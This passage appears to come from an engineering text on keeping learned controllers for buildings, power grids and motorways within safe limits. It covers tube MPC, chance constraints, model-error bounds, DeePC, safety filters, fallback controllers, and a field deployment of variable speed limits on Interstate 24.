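As the earlier fit to feedback records showed, ordinary accuracy tests can miss an error in how a model responds to an input. Jiang and Dong (2024), in *Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control*, trained two networks to predict the temperature of a simulated house in Denver. One was an LSTM, a common type of neural network for sequences. They built the other so that more cooling always lowers the predicted temperature. The LSTM was more accurate, with an average error of 0.36 °C against 0.75 °C, but it sometimes predicted that more cooling would warm the house.

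Jiang and Dong then ran a predictive controller on each model. They measured discomfort in degree-hours, the number of degrees outside the permitted range multiplied by the time spent there. On their example day, an ordinary thermostat scored 14 degree-hours, the constrained network 0.57 and the LSTM 89. The LSTM implied that heating would cool the house, and heating wasn't available in summer, so the controller left the air conditioning off.

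More data may not fix this. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that an LSTM's wrong responses increased with more training data. The likely reason is again that, under routine control, cooling runs hardest when the house is warm.

A quick test is to set the model's input to its maximum and then to zero, and check that each prediction changes in the right direction. The size of the change needs checking too. One of Jiang and Dong's networks got the direction right and had an average error of only 0.6 °C, but its predicted temperature barely changed between full cooling and none.

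### Restricting the search

An obvious precaution is to limit actions to the range in the records. In the two-room task, this raised success from 39 to 52 per cent. In a task that involved moving a cube with a robot arm, it didn't reduce the share of solved problems that the planner went on to lose, because nearly all the actions were already within range, although their sequence was unfamiliar.

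Boney and colleagues added a penalty for unfamiliar sequences of states and actions. They trained a second network to remove noise from recorded sequences and used its error as the penalty, since it does this badly for sequences unlike the recorded ones. On a simulated running robot, the penalty raised the average return of a planner that works by sampling from 10,955 to 12,967. A planner that follows the model's gradients failed completely without the penalty and scored 12,796 with it.

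Tian and colleagues use a small network to infer, from the predicted states, which actions produced them. If the inferred actions differ from the planned ones, the plan relies on a transition that the training data do not support, and the method penalises the plan. This raised success in the two-room task from 39 to 76 per cent and added 0.2 per cent to the planning time. On the cube task with replanning, the method raised success from 70 to 81 per cent, which suggests that replanning alone did not fully solve the problem.

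Infrastructure engineers can get some of the same benefit by limiting the rate of change, as in Google's cooling trial. All these measures make bad plans less likely, but none of them limits how far the plant may deviate from its plan.

### Tube MPC

In tube model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans far enough inside the limits that the plant stays within them even when it deviates from the plan. The tube is the band around the plan in which the plant must stay. At each step, the controller applies the planned action plus a correction for the current deviation.

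Take the plant from the earlier examples, and let y be the deviation of a voltage from its nominal value, as a fraction of that value, with a limit of 0.05:

y(k+1) = 0.9y(k) + 0.5u(k) + w(k)

Here w is the total error in the model's prediction. Suppose tests show that each coefficient is correct to within 0.05. If y stays within 0.05 and u within 0.1, the coefficient errors contribute at most 0.0025 and 0.005 to w. If random disturbances add at most 0.0025, w stays within 0.01.

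Let z be the planned value of y, v the planned action and e = y − z the deviation. Applying u = v − 0.8e gives

e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) + w(k)

In the worst case, w is 0.01 in the same direction at every step, and the deviation approaches 0.01 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.02. The controller therefore plans with a limit of 0.03 instead of 0.05. The correction also uses up to 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 of the actuator's range, which leaves 0.084 for the plan. Without the correction, the deviation could reach 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, twice the original limit of 0.05, and no plan would be acceptable.

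Suppose w can really reach 0.02, perhaps because passing clouds disturb the voltage more than anyone measured. The deviation can then reach 0.04 and the voltage 0.07, so the guarantee fails. If the plan is at its limit of 0.03, two errors of 0.02 in the same direction are enough to bring the voltage to 0.06, and a systematic error always pushes in the same direction. If the designer had known the true bound, the plan would have had to stay within 0.01. With a bound of 0.025, the plan would have no room at all.

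The effect of model error also depends on how large an action the controller may take. If the limit is 0.2 instead of 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the input coefficient can have twice the effect. The bound on w then rises to 0.015, the tube widens to 0.03, and the plan has to stay within 0.02.

An acceptable plan must also exist at every cycle, so designers usually require each plan to end in a region where a simple controller is known to keep the plant within its limits. The error bound must hold for every state and every action the controller might choose. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, explicitly assume that, with a chosen probability, the model error stays inside a given set at all times and for all states and actions. They note that finding this set for a nonlinear plant usually means solving a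 hard optimisation problem, which can be done approximately on a grid of points. With eight variables and ten points for each, the grid has 100 million combinations.

A tube can narrow as the controller collects more data. In *Risk-aware and Robust Approaches for Machine Learning-supported Model Predictive Control*, Morabito (2024) develops a tube controller for processes that repeat, such as batches in a bioreactor. Under certain assumptions, the region in which it can operate safely is shown to grow from one run to the next. The thesis also presents a simpler design that steers away from regions where the model is uncertain, but does not guarantee that the plant stays within its limits. This kind of improvement is harder to achieve on a road network because no two rush hours start from the same state.

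### Chance constraints and scenarios

Tubes designed for the worst case can be too wide to be useful, and some disturbances have no firm upper limit. A chance constraint requires the plant to respect a limit only with a stated probability:

P(the limit holds) ≥ 1 − ε

The designer has to specify whether the limit on the probability of a violation applies to each step or to a whole sequence of steps. Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2025), in *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning*, apply it to a whole sequence and divide the risk evenly among the steps. Keeping the chance of a violation below 0.25 per cent at each step is enough to keep the chance of any violation over 20 steps below 5 per cent. If the 5 per cent applied to each step instead, a controller that acts every 30 seconds could commit an average of 144 violations a day.

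The scenario method replaces the probability with samples. The controller draws a number of possible disturbance sequences, and accepts only plans that respect the limits in all of them. The method works best if the problem is convex, which means, roughly, that any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable and that a mixture never costs more than the same mixture of their costs. Linear models with linear limits and quadratic costs meet this condition. For convex problems, a standard sufficient number of samples is

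N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

where ε is the permitted probability of violation, β the probability that the samples happened to be so unrepresentative that the result fails, and d the number of quantities the optimiser can choose. For ε = 0.05, β = one in a million and d = 10,

N ≥ 40 × (13.8 + 10) ≈ 952.6

so 953 independent samples are enough.

The formula contains d because an optimiser with more freedom can fit its plan more closely to its particular samples, which is another form of exploitation. A plan with 20 steps and 5 valves has 100 free quantities and needs 4,553 samples. Raising the confidence adds far fewer samples, since reducing β to one in a billion increases the original figure only to 1,229.

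A lower probability of violation requires more samples. Suppose a limit protects against a hazard, and the owner wants to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour for a controller that acts every 30 seconds. The permitted probability is then about 8 × 10⁻⁸ per step, and the formula requires about 570 million samples. Chance constraints are therefore better suited to limits on comfort or service, and hazards need another kind of protection.

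Infrastructure data violate the independence condition more often than any other. A detector that reports every 10 seconds produces 953 records in under three hours, but they all come from the same afternoon. If only separate days count as independent, collecting 953 independent records takes 2.6 years, and the road layout may change in that time.

The formula does not apply to non-convex problems, which include most that use neural-network models. For these problems, Airaldi and colleagues add a small safety margin to the constraint and suggest choosing the number of samples by experiment or from conservative bounds. They also assume that the plant's dynamics are known and that only the disturbances are random. With a learned model, the samples have to include the model's errors as well.

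Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Learning MPC with Limited Model Knowledge and Data*, base their controller's safety margin on recorded differences between predictions and measurements. The controller considers every probability distribution within a certain distance of the recorded one, and shifts the limits far enough to satisfy the chance constraint for the worst of them. This distance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. They tested the method on simulated fast charging of a battery and simulated driving around obstacles. The method still requires the recorded errors to come from the same source as future ones, and Kandel and Moura warn that engineers may have sampled a plant only where it behaves almost linearly.

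### Where the error bound comes from

Both the tube and the chance constraint rely on an assumption about how large the model's errors can be. An assumption that holds for a typical plan may fail for the plan the optimiser selects. Suppose a 95 per cent band fails equally often on either side, so 2.5 per cent of plans would turn out worse than the band allows. Among 100 plans with independent errors, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or 92 per cent. Such a plan looks better than it is, so the optimiser is likely to pick it.

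**Physical limits** avoid this difficulty because they hold for every plan. A solar farm can't lose more power than it was producing. If at most 1,800 vehicles an hour can reach a stop line in one lane, no more than five arrive in 10 seconds. The limits are correct only if the engineer has the right ratings and layout, which may not be the case if an owner adds panels without telling the utility, or if a closed road sends its traffic to a lane that nobody expected to be full. The larger drawback is that physical limits are wide. Five vehicles every 10 seconds add up to 30 in a minute, about as many as a 200-metre lane can hold, so the limit allows anything from an empty lane to a full one.

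Gaussian processes report a variance with each prediction, and designers often use a multiple of the standard deviation as the error bound. According to Wabersich and colleagues, such a bound can be made rigorous if the plant's true response has a bounded norm in a space of functions determined by the Gaussian process, which means the response must be about as smooth as the designer assumed. Infrastructure breaks this assumption whenever something switches, such as when an inverter disconnects at a certain voltage, a second pump starts, or drivers all leave the motorway at the same exit once they see the queue. The variance may not increase in these cases because, for fixed settings, it depends on where the records were taken and not on their values. A surprising measurement therefore changes the predicted mean but not the variance, unless the engineer refits the settings.

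**Model ensembles** consist of several networks trained with different random starting values or different parts of the data, and their disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. This works only if the networks disagree wherever they are wrong, which no general theorem guarantees. If an archive contains no hot day with slow fans, every network has to extrapolate, and networks built in the same way may extrapolate alike. An ensemble fitted to the earlier feedback records, with a penalty on large coefficients, would agree almost perfectly on the wrong sign for the effect of the input. In experiments by Boney and colleagues, using an ensemble did not prevent the gradient planner from failing completely on the running robot.

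**Conformal prediction** sets the bound from recorded errors. The engineer sets aside, say, 199 records that were not used to train the model, sorts the model's errors on them by size and, for 95 per cent coverage, takes the 190th smallest as the bound. The next error will be within that bound with a probability of at least 95 per cent, however poor the model is. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case could equally well have been any of the records set aside. The assumption fails when the season changes, and also when the controller is connected, because an optimiser then chooses the plant's actions instead of the old control rule. Calibrating on records made under the new controller fixes the second problem, but the controller must then run before the bound is known.

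Even when exchangeability holds, the coverage is only an average. If incidents affect 5 per cent of the records, a bound that covers 99 per cent of errors in ordinary traffic and 19 per cent during incidents still has an overall coverage of 95 per cent. Setting the bound at the largest recorded error does not solve the problem, because with 1,000 calibration records and a prediction every 30 seconds, a larger error can be expected about once every eight hours.

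### Predicting from recorded trajectories

Data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) predicts by combining stored recordings of inputs and outputs, without fitting any coefficients. For the plant above, suppose one recording starts at y = 1 with no input and moves to 0.9, and another starts at 0 with an input of 1 and moves to 0.5. To predict what happens from y = 2 with an input of −1, the controller takes twice the first recording minus the second and gets 2 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3, which is also what the plant's true coefficients, 0.9 and 0.5, give.

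In general, the controller cuts a long recording into overlapping windows, which become the columns of a Hankel matrix. At every MPC cycle it finds a weighted sum of the columns that matches the last few measurements and gives the best predicted future. A theorem by Willems and others guarantees that, for a linear plant whose behaviour doesn't change, such sums cover every possible trajectory if the recorded input varied enough, which is again the persistent excitation condition. If the recording were made under the rule u = −y, every window would be a multiple of the same one, and no weighted sum could start at y = 2 with u = −1.

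DeePC's optimiser can also exploit prediction errors, by choosing weights that combine the noise in the recorded data to make the predicted result look better than it is. If each recorded output contains independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the error in a prediction with weights g₁, g₂ and so on has a standard deviation of σ√(g₁² + g₂² + …). For the weights 2 and −1, this is about 2.2σ. Practical versions therefore penalise large weights.

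Daabak, Häberle and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forced Oscillations in Power Systems via Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, tested the method on a simulated grid with four generators. A load resembling a data centre that runs AI workloads rose and fell by 50 megawatts about once every two seconds, close to a natural frequency of the grid. The controller adjusted the voltage regulator of one generator. These are the sizes of the resulting oscillations:

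| Control at generator 1 | Power, generator 1 | Voltage, generator 1 | Power, generator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20.19 MW | 0.26% | 16.93 MW |
| Conventional stabiliser | 2.65 MW | 0.67% | 20.63 MW |
| DeePC | 0.55 MW | 0.75% | 20.97 MW |
| Both | 0.27 MW | 0.75% | 21.01 MW |

DeePC controlled its target quantity very well, but the voltage swings nearly tripled, and a generator elsewhere on the grid oscillated more than it did with no control. The conventional stabiliser had almost the same side effects. A utility would want the cost function to cover the whole grid before calling the result an improvement.

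The test conditions were also favourable. Daabak and colleagues collected 45 seconds of data, with added noise, while the cyclic load was already running, so the recordings contained the disturbance that the controller would later face. They did not update the recordings afterwards. The controller had to choose 4,351 weights every hundredth of a second. A simulation can be paused while the solver runs, but on a real generator the solver would have to finish within that hundredth of a second.

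In a smaller hardware test, reported in *Quadratic Regularization of Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2020), noise was first injected into a laboratory power converter to collect data. The converter then followed a step of 0.3 of its rated value in its power target, with a rise time of 0.02 seconds. In *Robust Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2021), only 0.12 seconds of noise provided enough data from a simulated converter. Converters suit the method because they react within milliseconds and tolerate small test signals. *A Data-Driven Optimal Control Architecture for Grid-Connected Power Converters* (2025) proposes replacing a converter's conventional control loops, which gives the method more control over the converter than adding a signal to an existing regulator would.

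In *Data-driven generalized perimeter control*, Rimoldi, Cenedese and colleagues (2026) applied DeePC to a detailed traffic simulation of Zürich. They divided the city into regions, and the controller set the share of green time at selected junctions to bring the traffic density in each region closer to the value at which flow is highest. They assumed that future travel demand was known, but no operator can know it exactly. They also conjectured that density responds almost linearly to green time. The controller performed worse with measurements of flow, or of both flow and density, than with density alone. This fits the motorway example in the previous section, where the response of flow changed sign in a jam.

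With DeePC, the engineer doesn't have to choose a model structure, but the benefit over fitting a linear model to the same records may be small. In *Decentralized Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Power System Oscillation Damping* (2019), both approaches damped the oscillations of a simulated four-area grid. *Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Grid-Connected Power Converters* (2019) reports that longer recordings make DeePC more robust to changes in the plant but slower, and it suggests MPC with a fitted model as the alternative for large systems. A fitted model is also easier to assess, because an engineer can see the sign and size of each response.

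### Choosing a method

For most infrastructure, tube MPC on a simple linear model is a sensible starting point. The designer can take the error bound from physical limits where these are narrow enough, and elsewhere from the model's errors on held-out weeks plus a margin. A chance constraint can replace the tube for limits that can occasionally be violated without harm. If the tube leaves too little room for a useful plan, the designer can improve the model, restrict the controller to smaller actions or narrow the operating envelope. If the designer instead reduces the assumed error until the controller works, the controller may violate the limits that the tube was meant to protect.

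| Method | Guarantee | Assumption | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on unfamiliar plans | None | The model is worst where data are scarce | Misses good plans that are new |
| Tube MPC | The plant stays within its limits | Errors never exceed the bound | Runs at a distance from the limit, 0.02 out of 0.05 in the example |
| Scenario method | Limits hold with a chosen probability | Convex problem, independent and representative samples | Some distance from the limit, and hundreds of predictions for each plan |
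| Limits shifted by recorded errors | Limits hold with a chosen probability | Future errors come from the same distribution | Large margins while records are few |
| Gaussian-process bound | Errors stay within the bound with a chosen probability | The response is as smooth as assumed | Wide margins away from the data, slow with many records |
| Ensemble spread | None in general | Members disagree where they are wrong | Several models to train and run |
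| Conformal bound | Covers a chosen share of errors on average | New cases resemble the calibration cases | Needs records kept out of training, and may be too wide in easy conditions |
| DeePC | Exact predictions if there is no noise | Linear, unchanging plant and varied records | Test signals on the plant, and a large optimisation at every step |

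## Adding independent limits, safety filters and a fallback controller

A tube or a chance constraint protects the plant only if the designer's bound on the model error is right. Engineers therefore also put safeguards between the learned controller and the plant to check commands before they reach a valve or a road sign. Some safeguards need no process model, while others need one nearly as good as the controller's. It makes sense to start with the ones that rely least on a model, because a safeguard that uses the controller's model can repeat the controller's mistakes.

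### Fixed bounds, rate limits and masks

The simplest safeguard clips each command to the band and rate limit that the engineer chose when deciding how much authority to give the model. If the chilled-water setting is 9 °C and the controller commands 15 °C, a rate limit of half a degree a minute means the chiller receives 9.5 °C. The result is the same whether a poor model, a software fault or an intruder produced the command.

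The device that clips commands also needs a rule for commands that arrive late or not at all. The learned controller needs feedback on which command the plant received. Otherwise it will base its next prediction on a setting that never took effect.

Masking does the same job for a controller that chooses from a list of actions, by removing the forbidden ones before it chooses. Suppose a policy gives probabilities of 10, 20, 30, 30 and 10 per cent to speed limits of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 miles per hour (mph), and a rule forbids anything above 50 at this sign. The mask sets the last two probabilities to zero and rescales the others to 17, 33 and 50 per cent. A mask can enforce any rule that a program can evaluate from known facts, such as which green lights conflict, but it doesn't help decide whether 50 is the right limit for the traffic. The designer also has to specify a default in case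 the mask removes every action.

### Barrier functions

Fixed limits take no account of the state of the plant. A rise of half a degree a minute is harmless in a server hall at 22 °C but not at 26.9 °C if the limit is 27. A barrier function, h, measures how far the plant is from its unsafe states. It is negative in those states and zero or positive elsewhere, and the controller must always satisfy

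dh/dt ≥ −σ(h)

where σ is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. The plant may approach the limit quickly from far away, but only slowly when it is close, and it may not cross. For the server hall, h could be 27 − T, where T is the temperature, and σ(h) could be 0.1h per minute. The hall may then warm by 0.2 °C a minute at 25 °C, but by only 0.05 °C a minute at 26.5 °C. To enforce this, a filter needs to know how each action affects the temperature over the next moment, but not over the next hour.

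The condition helps only if the controller can meet it. If extra cooling takes four minutes to arrive, a hall at 26.5 °C may go on warming by 0.5 °C a minute whatever the filter does, so 27 − T is not a valid barrier function. Finding a valid one is hard. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, start from a Lyapunov function and use an optimisation program to enlarge the region it certifies as safe. They also describe training a neural network as a candidate, then using a solver to look for states in which the candidate breaks the conditions. Both methods require equations for the plant. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, report that barrier functions become harder to find as the number of variables grows, and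 that predictive filters generally work better for large systems.

### One decision cycle of a predictive safety filter

A predictive safety filter uses MPC to check each command as it arrives, so it does not need a barrier function worked out in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed such a filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed to work with any reinforcement learning algorithm. The filter's only objective is to change the proposed action as little as possible, but it must also find a backup plan that keeps the plant within its limits and ends in a state where a known controller can hold it indefinitely.

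Suppose 50 per cent cooling balances the heat from the servers in a hall, and each percentage point below that lets the hall warm by 0.01 °C a minute. The cooling can change by at most 25 points a minute, and the temperature limit is 27 °C. The plan may end at any temperature up to 27 °C if cooling is then at 50 per cent, because the hall can hold that temperature. One cycle then runs as follows.

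1. The filter reads a temperature of 26.4 °C and a cooling level of 25 per cent. To save energy, the learned controller proposes to switch the cooling off.
2. The filter predicts a temperature of 26.9 °C after one minute, which is within the limit.
3. It looks for a backup plan from there. Even if the cooling rises as fast as possible, to 25 per cent and then to 50, the temperature reaches 27.15 °C. The proposal therefore fails.
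4. The filter searches for the closest action that does have a backup plan and finds 7.5 per cent. Cooling levels of 7.5, 32.5 and 50 per cent bring the hall to 26.825 °C, then to 27 °C, and hold it there.
5. It applies 7.5 per cent and stores the rest of the plan.
6. A minute later it measures again and tests the next proposal. If it can't find a new plan in time, it applies the stored 32.5 per cent.

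A filter that looked only one minute ahead would have accepted the original proposal. Looking three minutes ahead is enough here, whereas a controller designed to save money may have to plan for a whole day of changing electricity prices. Wabersich and colleagues built their filter on the same difference. In their example, a short prediction is enough to check that a car can still brake to a low speed, but planning a comfortable ride requires a much longer one.

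The stored plan works only if the model is right. If the servers give off enough extra heat to warm the hall by another 0.05 °C a minute, the temperature after the first minute is 26.875 °C and the stored plan takes it to 27.1 °C. No other plan does better. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that small deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimisation that steers the plant back to where the original filter works. It always has a solution because it may exceed the limits at a penalty, but the plant may already have crossed its limit. Planning against tightened constraints, as in tube MPC, avoids the violation if the designer has a valid bound on the model's error.

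Frauenknecht and colleagues deal with the lack of such a bound for neural networks. Their filter uses an ensemble and calculates, for each predicted quantity, the ratio

G = noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks' predictions)

If the noise variance is 0.04 and the networks' predictions have a variance of 0.01, G is 0.8. The filter accepts a plan only if its average G stays above a threshold. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that earlier ensemble-based filters, which lacked this restriction, failed frequently. On simulated benchmarks, the new filter made exploration substantially safer than the earlier ones did, and the controllers learned about as well as they did without a filter.

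The proof covers the full filter, but the experiments used a simplified version. The proof also assumes that the ensemble has negligible systematic error wherever its members agree. As the previous section showed, the members of an ensemble trained on routine feedback records can agree almost perfectly on the wrong sign for an input's effect. G would then be close to 1, and the filter would accept the plan.

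Some systems change too fast for a controller to run an optimisation at every step. In *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025) handle such systems by calculating safe actions in advance and interpolating between them. The safety guarantee holds only near the states covered in training. They tested the method on a simulated flexible aircraft wing.

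### Switching to a fallback controller

A filter can also hand control of the plant to a fallback controller instead of correcting individual commands. In the Simplex architecture, a decision module switches between an unverified advanced controller and a simpler baseline controller that engineers have verified to be safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) cites a 1998 conference paper that presented Simplex as a way to upgrade control systems safely while they run.

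The decision module has to switch early enough for the fallback controller to act. If the temperature can rise by 0.5 °C a minute and the fallback needs 4 minutes to take effect, the hall may warm by another 2 °C after the switch. A limit of 27 °C therefore requires switching at

27 − 0.5 × 4 = 25 °C

This assumes that the module measures the temperature continuously and exactly. If it checks only once a minute, the temperature may pass the threshold just after a check and rise another 0.5 °C before the next one. If the thermometer may also read 0.3 °C too low, the threshold has to be 24.2 °C.

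The fallback's delay can depend on what the learned controller did earlier. A delay of four minutes may be right when a chiller is already running. If the learned controller has turned off the last chiller to save energy and a restart takes 15 minutes, the threshold drops to 19.5 °C, which is colder than most halls are kept. A separate rule therefore has to keep one chiller running. Engineers also need to test the handover from unusual states. An old controller may have run the hall for ten years without ever starting from 25 °C with nearly closed valves.

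Damare and colleagues derive the switching rule from a barrier function, h. At each step, the module predicts h at the end of the next control period and subtracts the largest possible error of that prediction. It switches to the fallback controller if the result is zero or less, or if any variable could leave the range for which that error limit holds.

Switching back from the fallback needs a stricter rule, or control would pass back and forth every few seconds. The module returns control only if h would stay positive for several more steps at its current rate of change and every variable would stay within its range. In the server hall, h = 25 − T. If the temperature is changing by 0.1 °C a minute and the required period is 10 minutes, control returns at 24 °C. Safety does not depend on this rule, because the module can always switch to the fallback again.

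Damare and colleagues applied the method to a microgrid, a small power system that can run connected to the main grid or on its own. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the voltage of a solar inverter. The fallback was a droop controller, which adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to power. They tested the system on an industry-standard real-time power simulator and report that it stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network, and that it did not switch to the fallback too readily. The simulator is more detailed than the equations behind the proof, so the test gives some evidence that the method tolerates model error, though it does not include the faults of a real inverter.

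### Does an unvalidated filter only move the problem?

A sceptical assessor might object that a safety filter also needs a model of the plant. If no such model has been validated, it is hard to see why anyone should trust the filter's predictions more than the controller's.

The objection is right about a filter that uses the same learned model as the controller, because the filter will pass plans that exploit the model's errors. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, caution that even methods that satisfy every constraint in theory may not do so in practice, partly because simulation models differ from real systems. They found real-world use mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management.

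However, keeping a plant within a limit can take far less knowledge than controlling it well. The 25 °C threshold depends on only two numbers, the hall's fastest possible temperature rise and the fallback's longest possible delay. Suppose the hall's power supply can deliver at most 60 kilowatts and it takes at least 7,200 kilojoules to warm the hall by 1 °C. If no other source heats the hall, it can warm by at most 60 × 60 / 7,200 = 0.5 °C a minute, whatever the learned controller does. Engineers can measure the fallback's delay in an afternoon. Minimising the energy bill, by contrast, requires knowing how each fan and valve affects each part of the hall over the coming hours.

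Errors in such bounds also have limited consequences. If the temperature actually rises by 0.6 °C a minute, a switch at 25 °C lets the hall reach 27.4 °C, and a separate cut-out at 30 °C would still have time to operate.

Independent safeguards work best for limits on the commands themselves, which a device can enforce exactly. Su and colleagues note that bounding the actions in a power system is straightforward, but keeping the resulting voltages and line flows within limits is much harder because the network responds nonlinearly.

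These protections fail when no action is safe. A filter can only choose among the available actions, and after a power line trips, every one of them may leave another line overloaded. On a motorway, a driver who has already passed the last sign before a sudden queue gets no further warning. Switching to a fallback controller doesn't help in these cases either. Operators have to act earlier, by running the system with enough reserve that a safe action remains after a single failure, and they still need a good model to work out how much reserve that takes.

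### Variable speed limits on Interstate 24

A motorway near Nashville, Tennessee, shows how simple safeguards can work in practice. On 8 March 2024, a learned policy began setting the speed limits on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 that carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. Every 30 seconds, it chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each of 67 overhead gantries, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first field deployment of its kind. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a longer evaluation.

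All the gantries use the same neural network. For each gantry, its inputs are the traffic speed and the share of time that vehicles cover the detector, at that gantry and the next one upstream. It also uses the limit just chosen for the next gantry downstream, so the program sets the limits one gantry at a time, moving upstream. Training rewarded the network for lowering the limit in congestion, slowing traffic gradually before a queue and allowing high speeds when the road was clear.

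The researchers trained the policy in a traffic simulator on seven miles of road with eight gantries upstream of a busy slip road. Each run simulated two hours of traffic, heavy in the first hour and half as heavy in the second. They assumed only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs, although those drivers also slow down the ones behind them. They then tested the policy on a simulation of all 34 westbound gantries, with different patterns of congestion and compliance.

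Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the simulated traffic differed from real traffic. They drew 1,000 observations from each of ten simulation runs and from the westbound peak hour on each of ten real days, then compared the sets by Wasserstein distance, a measure of how much one distribution must shift to match another. The simulation runs closely resembled one another and the real days varied more, but simulated and real traffic differed more than the sets within either group. They consider the policy robust to this mismatch because the safeguards seldom had to correct it. The rarity of corrections is evidence that the policy kept to the rules on a real road, but not that the limits it set were as good for traffic as they had been in simulation.

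The policy's output passes through the following safeguards before it reaches a sign.

1. A mask removes any limit more than 10 mph above that of the next gantry downstream. A sequence of 70, 60, 50 is therefore possible, but 70, 50, 30 is not. This follows the US manual on traffic signs. The training reward encouraged such gradual steps but did not ensure them.
2. A speed-matching rule keeps the lowest and highest limits close to the actual traffic speed. If the policy chooses 30, or chooses 70 on a crowded road, the rule takes the measured speed and rounds it up to the next multiple of ten. If the policy chose 30 while traffic was moving at 44 mph, the sign would show 50, or 40 if the next sign showed 30. The traffic centre wanted limits that it could easily explain to drivers, even though this excludes more unusual ways of breaking up traffic waves.
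3. A cap applies the legal maximum, which is 55 or 65 mph on some stretches, or a lower value that operators set for roadworks.
4. A smoothing rule, which the researchers call debouncing, prevents a single sign from showing a higher limit than both its neighbours, as in 30, 60, 50.

In the last rule, the 2024 paper replaces the high value with the lower of its two neighbours, and the 2025 paper replaces it with the higher. Using the lower neighbour can create a new peak. For example, 30, 60, 50, 40 becomes 30, 30, 50, 40, where the 50 is now higher than both its neighbours. Using the higher neighbour gives 30, 50, 50, 40.

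The order of the safeguards can also cause trouble, because the mask compares each limit with the downstream one before the cap applies. If a sign capped at 55 mph came directly after one showing 70, drivers would face a 15 mph drop even though both limits had passed the mask. Whether this can happen depends on where the lower caps begin. Checking the final limits avoids the problem. In the Nashville system, the traffic centre's software, SmartWay CS, verifies that the proposed limits meet all the constraints before posting them.

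This table shows the percentage of decisions in which each safeguard changed the policy's choice, out of about 34 million made between 8 March and 8 September 2024.

| Gantries and period | Unchanged | Speed matching | Maximum limit | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, westbound | 81.3 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 |
| All, eastbound | 87.4 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Without lower maxima, westbound | 98.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
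| Without lower maxima, eastbound | 97.6 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Without lower maxima, westbound peak | 93.0 | 5.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Without lower maxima, eastbound peak | 86.5 | 11.7 | 0 | 1.8 |

The 98 per cent figure excludes the gantries with lower maximum limits. The 2024 paper lists six westbound and four eastbound, while the 2025 paper lists six in each direction. Excluding them is reasonable when judging the policy, since it never learned about lower maxima and the cap corrects it whenever the road is clear. But the policy still needed more than half a million corrections at the remaining gantries in six months. These were most frequent at peak times, when the limits matter most. Almost any policy would show 70 on an empty road at night and need no correction.

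The figures also describe the policy's output after masking, so they do not measure how often the network would have broken the 10 mph rule on its own.

### Warnings and crashes on Interstate 24

The researchers tested the warnings on a four-mile section where cameras track individual vehicles. They reconstructed typical journeys on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. When traffic slowed below 30 mph between two gantries, the upstream sign should already have shown 30. The learned policy achieved this in 88.6 per cent of cases, compared with 74.4 per cent for an earlier rule-based algorithm. Their false warning rates were almost the same, at 1.6 and 1.7 per cent.

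This is good evidence for the learned policy, although the rule-based algorithm ran only in the background, on traffic that was responding to the learned policy's signs. The choice of data mattered nearly as much as the choice of algorithm. With roadside radar data as input, the policy appeared to succeed 98.0 per cent of the time when judged by the same radar, but 88.6 per cent when judged by cameras. The camera-judged rate rose to 94.0 per cent when the policy used camera data as input.

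The policy also reacted to unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rule-based algorithm. Reports in the traffic centre's database came more than nine minutes after the congestion began. Some staff now treat an unusual speed limit as a sign of a possible incident and check nearby cameras.

The crash results provide much less evidence about the learned policy. Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before variable speed limits began, on 20 June 2023, with crashes in the year after. They separated crashes near an active sign (one showing a limit below the maximum) from the rest. For the earlier year, they ran the algorithm on old traffic data to work out when the signs would have been active.

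| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The abstract reports a 26 per cent reduction in the crash rate, which appears to be the sum of the 14 per cent fall and the 12 per cent rise. Total crashes barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6 per cent. If crashes near active signs would otherwise have risen by 12 per cent, as the other crashes did, the signs reduced them by about 24 per cent. This assumption is plausible, but the two groups differ because active signs are mostly in congested traffic.

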